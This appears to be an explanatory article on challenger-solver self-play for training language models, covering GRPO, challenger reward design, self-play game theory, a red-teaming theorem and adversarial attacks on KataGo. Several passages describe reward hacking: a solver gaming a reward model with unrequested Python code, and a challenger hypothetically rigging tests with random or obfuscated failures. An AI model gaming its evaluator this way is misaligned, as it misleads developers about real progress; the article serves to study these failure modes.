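# Challenger-solver self-play for generating harder tasks and finding weaknesses in AI agents

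## What a challenger-solver loop is and how one round works

A challenger-solver loop is a method of training AI systems, today mostly language models, in which a model both writes and attempts the training tasks. The challenger role produces tasks such as arithmetic questions, programming problems or, in security work, attacks. The solver role attempts them, and both roles learn from the result, though the aim is to improve the solver. As the solver gets better, the challenger should stop being rewarded for easy tasks and shift towards harder ones. The solver would then train on a curriculum, a changing sequence of tasks, that no person had to write. Much of the research since 2025 concerns the ways this process goes wrong.

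The names of the roles vary. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists "proposer" and "questioner" as other words for the challenger, and "reasoner" for the solver. The two roles can share one model or use separate ones. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a single model acts as challenger whenever it receives a special prompt asking for a task. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts a challenger and a solver from the same base model and then optimizes them separately.

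### One round, with numbers

The simplest example is arithmetic, one of three subjects on which *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) tests such a loop. The challenger receives one prompt that names the topic and no example problems. After ten training steps, it wrote 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7, which equals 556.

Before the solver uses any computation on the task, a filter can now check it, for example by testing whether the expression parses or repeats an earlier one. Yu and colleagues penalize the challenger for invalid or repetitive questions. They also filter a second time, after the solver's attempts, and train the solver only on questions it answers correctly between 30% and 70% of the time. A filter that decides which tasks enter the training pool is called an admission gate.

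The solver then makes several separate attempts at the same task. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the attempts can differ. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and gets 556 in five of them. In two others, it works strictly from left to right and gets 178.86. In the last, it makes a subtraction error and gets 546.

Next, an evaluator produces the reward. Here it could be a verifier, a program that checks answers by rule. A few lines of Python would compute the expression and give each attempt a 1 if it matches and a 0 if it does not. Five attempts get a 1, so the solve rate *s*, the share of attempts that the evaluator judges correct, is 5/8, or 0.625. This is a frontier task, meaning one that the current solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

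Chen and colleagues treated the solver's most common answer as correct instead of computing the arithmetic in Python, because they wanted a method that would also work where no program can supply the answer. An answer that a model produces and that training treats as correct without verification is called a pseudo-label. In the example, the most common answer is also 556, so the result is the same. But if five of the eight attempts had worked from left to right, the pseudo-label would have been 178.86, and the round would have trained the solver to ignore the order of operations.

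Chen and colleagues considered having the challenger supply an answer with each question, but saw no reason to trust it over the solver's answer, since in most such systems both start from the same pretrained model and are equally prone to error. For programming, where checking a program is often easier than writing one, the challenger instead supplies five unit tests with each problem (small checks that run the program on a given input and compare the output with the expected one). The solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes. This is more reliable than a vote, but a model still writes the tests, so a wrong test can produce a wrong reward.

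The choice of evaluator matters more than almost any other design choice. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve "verifier" for evaluators with some guarantee of soundness and call a learned or prompted evaluator a "judge". They read the literature as suggesting that models trained on their own output improve where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and do worse where they cannot.

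The last step updates both roles. The solver's rewards are the eight scores. The challenger's reward depends on how the solver did. In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, the challenger gets a reward of 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree, as they do on this task. Other systems use graded rewards.

### How scores become learning

The loop updates a model's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, through reinforcement learning. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-reward responses become more probable and low-reward responses less probable. This requires scores for the model's own attempts, but no worked solutions.

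A score by itself is hard to use, however, because a 1 on a trivial question says little. The algorithm needs a baseline, some idea of how well the model normally does on this task. Most of the language-model loops get theirs from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which came out of the DeepSeekMath project. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the idea as a comparison of several answers to one question. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which *RePO* (2025) writes as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

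$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

In the example, the mean of the eight rewards is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The update makes the five correct solutions more likely and the three wrong ones less likely, and each wrong attempt has a larger effect because there are fewer of them. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut for rewards that are only 0 or 1, in which a correct attempt's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct attempts. For a group of eight, the formula gives these values:

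| Correct attempts | Solve rate | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

The top and bottom rows show why difficulty matters so much in challenger-solver loops. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the solver learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent, and notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples replacements. A challenger that writes only frontier tasks would avoid wasting these attempts.

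In the second row, the single success among eight attempts gets a very large weight, but *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* points out that it gets this weight even when the model found the answer by chance. A loop that pushes towards the limit of the solver's ability will probably run into this case often.

The challenger can learn by the same kind of comparison, but between tasks instead of attempts. Kuba and colleagues have it write a batch of queries, have the solver answer each one several times, and compare the solver's average reward on each query with the average over the batch. They subtract the mean but skip the division by the standard deviation. The update makes the challenger more likely to write the queries on which the solver scored below the batch average. Their updates also include a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This penalty is common in reinforcement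 learning on language models, but it has an extra use here because, they write, the challenger could otherwise end up producing strings that are hard to answer only because they are meaningless.

The next round then begins with a slightly different challenger and solver. In the arithmetic run of Chen and colleagues, the challenger started with 563 + 247 − 189, and by step 20 it was posing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. These hand-picked samples give an idea of what a curriculum looks like, but they are not a measurement.

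### What sets it apart from its neighbours

The method is called asymmetric self-play because its two roles, which may or may not share weights, learn from each other while doing different jobs. In the better-known form of self-play, a program plays a game such as chess or Go against a copy of itself. Both players do the same job, the rules determine who won, and winning is exactly the skill the programmers want. In a challenger-solver loop, one side sets the tasks and the other works on them. No rule guarantees that the tasks are worth solving, and a good score inside the loop matters only if the solver also does better on tasks from outside it.

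Challenger-solver loops are also closely related to synthetic data generation, in which a strong "teacher" model often writes examples for a second model to learn from. Chen and colleagues observe that developers usually generate these examples before training starts and leave them fixed, so questions the second model masters early remain in the training set. In a loop, the solver's latest results influence what the challenger writes next.

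A model can also write hard questions or attacks to test a finished system. This produces a list of failures but leaves the system unchanged. A challenger-solver loop uses the failures to train the solver before the next batch of tasks.

### From board games to language models

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) traces self-play from Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program through backgammon in the 1990s to Go in 2016. Its own contribution was to give the two sides different jobs. The challenger, called Alice, sets a task by doing it herself. She moves around a simulated environment, changes some things and stops. The solver, Bob, must then either undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. Alice's reward rises with the time Bob takes and falls with the time she took, so her best move is to set the simplest task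 that Bob cannot yet do.

In a small maze with a light switch, a key and a door, this produced a curriculum. In the plotted training run, the challenger touched no objects at first, then one, and later two and three. A challenger that acted at random never used more than one. In a simpler environment, a corridor of 25 positions, a random challenger helped the solver at the start but later held it back because it never set a long walk. So it mattered that the challenger learned too, rather than just supplying variety.

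Sukhbaatar and colleagues then found that self-play reduced the number of practice episodes the solver needed to learn a separate target task, such as reaching a flag in the maze. Their count excludes the self-play episodes, so it overstates the method's benefit when computing time is limited. The gain also shrank when the self-play tasks conflicted with the target task, for example when they taught the solver to leave off a light that it would later need on.

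Four years later, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the target tasks from training in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), which used a simulated robot arm at a table. The challenger moves objects about, and the arrangement it leaves becomes the solver's goal. The challenger gets its main reward if the solver fails. If the challenger moves nothing or knocks an object off the table, the goal is invalid and the episode ends. The researchers tested the solver on tasks they had designed by hand and kept out of training. With one or two blocks, the solver learned to push, flip, pick up and stack. Solvers trained directly on those tasks, even with the team's best hand-made curricula, never learned to pick up or stack.

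One of the control experiments suggests that these results depended on imitation as well as the curriculum. The challenger had produced every goal through its own movements, so each goal had at least one known solution, and the solver practised by imitating those movements on the goals it had failed. Without this imitation, the solver failed every held-out block task.

Language models lack this advantage, because a model can write a question without answering it, and the question may have no answer. After 500 iterations in a run by Kuba and colleagues, the challenger generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for instructions for building a submarine that dives to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. The second prompt is certainly harder, but it's not obvious that a solver could fulfil it.

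Among the language-model versions, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) used Python as the verifier, while *R-Zero* (August 2025) used majority votes. Kuba and colleagues (September 2025) applied the idea to general instructions. Yu and colleagues found that earlier loops often stop improving or even get worse, so they put a small share of human-written examples back in. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extended the approach to agents that search for information.

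### Why build one

The most common reason given for using these loops is that reinforcement learning needs many tasks and people write them slowly. Kuba and colleagues argue that both the number and the intellectual level of human queries limit what a model can learn. *Absolute Zero* raises a more speculative concern that if AI systems one day surpass people, human-written tasks may have little left to teach them.

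Fixed sets of tasks also become less useful as models improve. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates that, on a fixed set of mathematics problems, a stronger model produces more groups of answers that are all correct, so training has to discard a larger share of the groups. That share levels off below 100% because the model still solves some problems only some of the time. Test sets have a similar problem, since a question that every model answers correctly no longer helps to compare models or find their weaknesses.

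A solver's weaknesses also change as it trains. Fixing one failure may leave another untouched or create a new one, so a list of an older model's failures is a poor guide to the current model. A challenger that learns from the current solver can in principle keep up with these changes. *Dr. Zero* explains that as its search agent improves, simple questions bring the challenger less reward, which pushes it towards more complex ones. Red-teaming loops use the same reasoning, with the challenger as attacker and the solver as defender.

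The loop depends on its evaluator because training raises the measured reward, which is only a stand-in for the improvement people want. Evaluator exploitation occurs when the reward rises without that improvement. In some experiments by Kuba and colleagues, the evaluator was a reward model, a neural network that scores how good a response is, and the solver learned to answer most queries with Python code, whether or not anyone had asked for code. The reward model gave Python responses high scores even though they would have been useless to a person with an ordinary question.

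To fix this, the researchers added a second score. A copy of the original model rates each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the request is clear and whether the response addresses it, and the result forms part of the reward for both roles. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. However, the second score is still one model's rating of another's text, so a solver that learned to game the first evaluator might, with enough training, learn to game this one.

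## What self-play guarantees in zero-sum games and what task generation loses

Programs that learned by self-play became the world's strongest Go and chess players, and game theory gives some reason to expect this. A challenger-solver loop uses self-play in a different kind of game, to which most of that theory does not apply.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

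An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game guarantees its player a minimum average result, called the "value" of the game, whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with equal probability. The strategy isn't guaranteed to exploit an opponent's mistakes, so a player who uses it also averages 0 against someone who always throws rock.

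A strategy's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent can beat it, beyond the value of the game. If someone throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. Nobody can do this calculation for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that an opponent trained to beat a particular program gives only a lower bound on that program's exploitability.

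Self-play doesn't automatically lead to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns the best reply to its latest opponent will learn paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, so the training record looks like steady progress, but the program is repeating the same three moves, and each version loses every round to the move that beats it.

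One solution is for the program to respond to the average of all past opponents instead of the latest one. Its choices still cycle, in longer and longer runs, but the overall frequency of each choice approaches one third. Wang and colleagues cite results of this kind for idealized forms of self-play, which practical systems only approximate.

### Why self-play could improve without limit, and where the argument fails

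The case for unlimited improvement in a game like Go has three premises:

1. The rules are fixed, and neither player can change them.
2. The rules determine who won, and winning is the skill that the developers want.
3. The opponent is a copy of the program, so it is always about equally strong.

If all of this holds, a program can win more games only by playing better, and each improvement also makes its opponent harder to beat. Training can then continue until the program plays perfectly. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) accept roughly this argument for Go and chess, given enough computing power and a large enough model. They argue that it fails for their own system, which trains one model both to put bugs into software and to repair them.

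Task generation first loses fixed rules, because the challenger's job is to invent the situation in which the solver has to perform. In Wei and colleagues' system, the challenger writes the bug, the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the test results. A narrower system such as *Absolute Zero*, which uses Python as its verifier, gives the challenger less freedom, but Wei and colleagues think this limits what can be learned. They write that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, but not the much larger body of knowledge in real codebases.

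Winning is also a weaker signal in task generation than in a zero-sum game, because the solver only has to satisfy an evaluator. Even a perfect verifier can only confirm that the solver can do the task, not that the task was worth learning.

I think the biggest difference is in the difficulty of the opponent.

A Go player can make the game harder for the opponent only by finding better moves, whereas a challenger can make a task harder without effort. For example, it takes one line to ask for the prime factors of a 2,000-digit number.

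In a toy example, the challenger can choose an easy, a frontier or an impossible task, and the solver makes eight attempts. Each entry gives the number before and after the solver practises.

| Task | Solve rate *s* | Challenger's reward if it earns 1 − *s* | Challenger's reward under the formula of Wei and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | −0.8 → −0.8 |
| Frontier | 0.5 → 0.875 | 0.5 → 0.125 | 0.1 → −0.575 |
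| Impossible | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | −0.8 → −0.8 |

A challenger that earns 1 − *s* is rewarded only when the solver fails, so it does best by setting an impossible task, both before and after the solver practices. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other player does. If the solver earns *s*, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. The game has an equilibrium in which the challenger sets impossible tasks and the solver fails them. The solver then gets its guaranteed minimum reward, which is zero, and learns nothing.

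The last column uses a reward that Wei and colleagues adapted from *Absolute Zero*. The challenger gets −1 for an invalid task, −α for a task that the solver always or never solves, and 1 − (1 + α)*s* for any other task, with α set to 0.8. The frontier task now earns the highest reward, but earns less once the solver has improved, which gives the challenger a reason to look for a new one. (Another remedy, regret, rewards the challenger for the gap between the solver's result and the best achievable result, which is zero on an impossible task.) But an impossible task now penalizes both players, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the equilibrium guarantee no longer applies.

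### How a challenger could win without teaching anything

Wei and colleagues argue that even with this improved reward, a sufficiently intelligent challenger could score the maximum while the solver learned nothing useful.

They start by working out which solve rate the challenger should aim for. The formula seems to favour the lowest rate above zero, but the loop only estimates the rate from a few attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is one in eight, all eight attempts will fail about 34% of the time, and the challenger will then get the penalty. For a true chance of success *p* and *G* attempts, the challenger's expected reward simplifies to

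$$R(p) = 1 - (1+\alpha)\left[p + (1-p)^G\right]$$

With eight attempts, this peaks at a *p* of about 0.26 for any α. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2.

The challenger then needs a task that the solver will pass with exactly this probability, however good the solver is. If the challenger can edit the tests, it can write one that passes or fails at random. If the developers require tests to give the same result each time, the challenger can compute the result from the text of the solver's code, so that each solution gets a fixed but arbitrary result. If they also require the original code to pass, the challenger can add an exception for it. And if they don't let the challenger edit the tests, it can hide the random failure in the codebase and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it.

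This would look like an excellent frontier task, but the result wouldn't depend on the quality of the solver's work, so training on it would reinforce noise. Wei and colleagues concede in a footnote that the version with scrambled code isn't technically a dominant strategy, since the solver could still make the result worse, although it has no incentive to.

This argument is theoretical, and they doubt that a challenger would necessarily find such a strategy in practice. They write that even a superintelligent challenger might not find it if it were unaware of its setting.

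Their other scenario, the "tunnel-vision" challenger, requires much less ingenuity and also applies to systems like *Absolute Zero*. The challenger finds one way to adjust difficulty and uses nothing else. For example, it could set long multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improves. It could also chain together tasks of medium difficulty, since a solver with a 60% chance of solving each of three independent tasks has about a 22% chance of solving all three. The solver might learn something at first, but it can't get better at multiplication forever, and the challenger has no reason to move on.

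Wei and colleagues propose three mitigations. The challenger should draw on large and varied real-world material, such as code repositories or documents. Developers should keep the challenger close to the strategy in its original instructions, though it can still learn to pass validity checks and to judge difficulty a little better. They also shouldn't use self-play to improve natural language without continuing to expose the models to current human language, because training two models only to understand each other does nothing to keep them writing like people.

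These precautions are sensible, but taking them means giving up the original argument for self-play, which is that more of it should bring a program closer to perfect play, as in Go. Wei and colleagues explicitly don't want so much self-play that it explores everything the rules of the challenger-solver game allow. Their training runs lasted 150 steps, so it's unclear how long a loop can run before the problem appears.

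### A safety theorem for attacker and defender

Red teaming is closer to a true zero-sum game, since the attacker's success is the defender's failure. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove a theorem about the kind of game behind its Self-RedTeam system, in which one language model plays both roles. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender responds, and a reward model scores the response. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. A plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. According to the theorem, if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

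To prove this, suppose that one prompt still drew an unsafe response at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The attacker can't improve at equilibrium, so its existing strategy must already hold the defender to −1. But the defender could then score 0 by refusing everything, so the pair wasn't at equilibrium.

The proof requires that the defender can always refuse, so the theorem guarantees very little about usefulness. A defender that refuses everything can be part of an equilibrium, as long as the attacker has some prompt on which no response scores above 0. Liu and colleagues avoid this outcome in training by penalizing refusals of harmless prompts. In an appendix, they treat "must not refuse benign queries" as a constraint on the defender and write that the theorem still applies unchanged. This claim seems to need more justification,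 because a defender that refuses everything violates the constraint and can no longer be used in the proof. The proof would need another defender that is safe on every prompt without refusing the harmless ones. Such a defender may exist, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

Real training also departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- The theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't establish that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They report that the defender's success rate in training settles near 100%, but this is against the current attacker, and rock-paper-scissors shows how little that can mean.
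- At an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In Self-RedTeam both roles share the same weights, so an update to one also changes the other.
- The proof lets the attacker choose any prompt at all. The trained attacker rewrites prompts from a fixed collection and earns a reward for preserving their original intent, so it may never try many of the prompts that would work.
- "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, including where the reward model is wrong.
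- The rewards for correct formatting and for preserving intent aren't part of the zero-sum score. Liu and colleagues interpret them as soft constraints, and the theorem then applies exactly only if the penalties are infinitely large.

So the theorem is a reason to train attacker and defender together, but it isn't evidence that any particular trained model is safe.

### The attacks on KataGo

Go satisfies every premise of the argument for self-play, so it is a good test of what self-play achieves under ideal conditions. When Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo in 2022, this open-source program, which had learned mainly by playing itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human player.

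The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and would have lost almost every game, so it followed a curriculum that began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when its win rate passed a threshold. Later, the curriculum also increased KataGo's search, measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

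The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which is well above the level needed for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

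The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. As in rock-paper-scissors, there is no consistent ranking of the players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo's developers began to respond in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later KataGo networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, an attacker and KataGo trained in turn for nine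 rounds. In the other, a vision transformer replaced the convolutional network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture.

| Defended network | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, which wins without a ring | 91% | 512 |
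| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker from the nine rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, retrained | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine-round experiment is the closest to an attacker-defender loop. In each round, the defender quickly learned to beat its current attacker more than 95% of the time, and it still beat the attackers from earlier rounds. These results overstated how well the defence worked. A separately trained attacker beat the final defender with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, using another version of the ring attack that a person would find no harder to counter.

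The defence did help when KataGo searched more. That attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, whereas the original adversary had kept winning even as search increased. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

They consider self-play a likely cause, since the vision transformer had the same weakness. A copy of a program is equally strong, but it also reasons in the same way, so it may never try the moves that would expose a shared weakness. This is a problem for the premise that a copy makes the ideal opponent, and it may be worse in loops where one language model is both challenger and solver. A separate attacker, however, found weaknesses that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited since KataGo's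 release in 2019. That is a good argument for training a challenger specifically to look for failures.

These win rates date from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has changed since. KataGo's training site announced a new large network in April 2026 and began using it for self-play. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has also released transformer-based networks. KataGo's training site rates new networks against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but these are all KataGo networks, so a high rating doesn't show whether an attacker trained to beat a new network could still do so.

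## How the challenger's reward defines useful difficulty

A task is useful if training on it improves the solver. Zhao and colleagues define the challenger's reward as the improvement they expect from training on a task. Measuring that improvement directly would take a separate training run for each task, so they estimate it from the solve rate *s*, which takes much less compute. Many other loops also use the solve rate, but their formulas favour different tasks.

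### The main rewards

Chen and colleagues give the challenger a reward of 1 whenever the solver's results on a task are mixed, which treats all such tasks as equally useful. Zhao and colleagues give a reward of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's success rate, except that tasks the solver always or never solves earn 0. This assumes that harder tasks are more useful as long as the solver succeeds at least once. They write that moderately difficult tasks earn the most, but their formula gives the highest reward to tasks with the lowest success rate above zero.

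Huang and colleagues aim for the middle with a reward of

$$1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Here the solver answers each question ten times, and *s* is the share of answers that match the most common one, not the share that are correct. It can't fall below 0.1, so a question that gets ten different answers still earns a reward of 0.2. If the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, *s* is 1 and the question counts as easy.

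The variance of the scores, *s*(1 − *s*), also peaks at one half but falls more slowly on either side. *ANCORA* (2026), a self-play system for verifiable reasoning, includes this variance as one possible reward. Its main run rewards the challenger only when exactly one attempt succeeds, partly because the exact solve rate is a noisy estimate.

Regret compares the solver with a better one instead of with a target solve rate. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED that estimates regret with a second solver. In their maze experiments, the challenger places the walls, the goal and the starting point, and both solvers try the maze several times. The estimate is

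$$\text{regret} \approx \text{second solver's best score} - \text{solver's average score}$$

The challenger and the second solver each earn the second solver's score minus the solver's, while the solver learns to reduce this difference. The challenger earns nothing for an impossible maze because both solvers score zero. If the score includes a bonus for speed, the challenger earns the most from the easiest maze that the second solver can finish but the solver can't.

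Dennis and colleagues then tested the solvers on hand-designed mazes. Solvers trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials in one difficult layout and 18% in another. Solvers whose challenger had simply tried to lower their score succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random mazes succeeded in 0% in both layouts.

The table shows these rewards for five tasks. The solver attempts each task eight times, and a verifier checks the attempts. The regret values are for a second solver that succeeds at least once.

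| Challenger's reward | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for any mixed result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − *s*, with 0 at the extremes | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 − 2\|*s* − ½\| | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *s*(1 − *s*) | 0 | 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.109 | 0 |
| 1 for exactly one success | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

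A challenger rewarded with 1 − *s* should look for tasks that the solver almost always fails, while one rewarded by either of the next two formulas should look for tasks that it solves half the time. Regret gives its highest reward to the task with no successes, because the second solver has shown that the task can be solved. But under GRPO, the solver learns nothing from that task because all eight of its attempts fail. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) makes the general point that a task can leave a solver a lot of room to improve without helping it improve.

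Calculating exact regret also requires the best possible policy for each task, which researchers rarely have. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common approximations on 2,500 layouts of a simulated robot-navigation task. Neither reliably picked out the layouts that the robot solved only some of the time, and both often led to training on layouts it had already mastered. A simpler method worked better. It sampled 5,000 random layouts by default, kept the 1,000 with the highest *s*(1 − *s*), and drew half of the training layouts from those.

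### The argument for one half

Rutherford and colleagues justify *s*(1 − *s*) by treating *s* as the chance that the solver gets a success to learn from and 1 − *s* as the room left for improvement. The product then roughly measures expected improvement. They also cite earlier work that derives the formula exactly for two simple learning problems.

GRPO also gives some support for aiming at a solve rate of one half. In a group of eight attempts, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8.0 when four attempts succeed, but only to 5.3 when one or seven do. The attempts therefore get the most total weight in the solver's update when half of them succeed.

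Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more formal argument, which Huang and colleagues cite as the motivation for their reward. It concerns the best policy that training could reach if it rewarded correct answers and penalized drift from the initial model, where β is the strength of the penalty. Bae and colleagues measure how far the initial policy is from this best policy using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They claim that this distance *D* satisfies

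$$D \ge \frac{s(1-s)}{2\beta^2}$$

The right-hand side is largest at *s* = ½, but the inequality doesn't hold as written. Up to a sign, their own exact expression for the distance is

$$D = \ln\left(1 - s + s\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{s}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 and *s* = ½, this formula gives a distance of about 4.3, below the supposed minimum of 12.5. At this β the distance is largest near *s* = 0.1, where it is about 6.7, so with a weak penalty the same argument would favour much harder tasks. The two formulas come close only when β is large and the penalty keeps the solver almost where it started. The distance also measures only how much the solver would have to change, not how fast it would learn or whether it would get better at anything else.

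Bae and colleagues provide better evidence for training on tasks of medium difficulty. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and kept only problems with solve rates in a band centred on one half. They report average gains of 4.2% and 4.5% across five benchmarks.

However, they chose from an existing collection of problems with known answers, and Rutherford and colleagues chose from random layouts. A challenger writes its own tasks and learns to write whatever earns the most reward. The argument for a success rate of one half assumes that an uncertain solver has something to learn. That may be reasonable for a collection of mathematics problems, but it's a weak assumption when a challenger is rewarded for any kind of uncertainty.

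### Sampling error

Every solve-rate reward also depends on a solve rate estimated from a few attempts. If a solver's true solve rate on a task is 5%, the chance that it fails eight attempts out of eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the loop then scores the task as impossible.

Estimating *s* from only a few attempts can reverse the intended ranking of tasks. Under 1 − *s*, a task with a true solve rate of 5% should earn 0.95, and one with a true rate of 50% should earn 0.5. With eight attempts, the 5% task earns only 0.29 on average, because all eight usually fail and the reward is then zero. The 50% task still earns about 0.5. The average reward peaks at a true solve rate of about 26%, the same as for the formula of Wei and colleagues. For the 5% task, the chance that every attempt fails drops below 5% only with 59 or more attempts.

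The zero reward is appropriate for the solver's next update, because eight failed attempts give the solver nothing to learn from. Over later updates, though, the challenger learns to avoid tasks that the solver could have started to learn from with more attempts.

Predicting difficulty without sampling the solver's answers creates a different error. Suppose the solver always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong, and the predictor can't tell the two kinds apart. It will predict a solve rate of one half for every question, although none produces mixed results. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), a method for choosing training questions, therefore trains its predictor on the variation within each group of attempts instead of only on the average success rate.

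### Four hard cases

More attempts would make the estimate of *s* more accurate without making *s* a better measure of usefulness, as four kinds of task illustrate.

The question "How many months have 28 days?" is ambiguous because the answer could be one or twelve. If a solver gives each answer half the time, the challenger earns the maximum reward under the formula of Huang and colleagues. They recognize that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed, and they train the solver only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers match. But a question with two plausible readings will often produce about five matching answers, so it can pass this filter. If a reference answer decides which reading is correct, the solver mostly learns to guess what the challenger meant.

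Rewards that peak at a solve rate of one half can be highest on tasks from which the solver can learn nothing. The random tests that Wei and colleagues describe can produce that solve rate whatever the solver does. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of GRPO with unreliable evaluators, calculates that learning slows as evaluator errors become more common and stops when the evaluator is wrong half the time.

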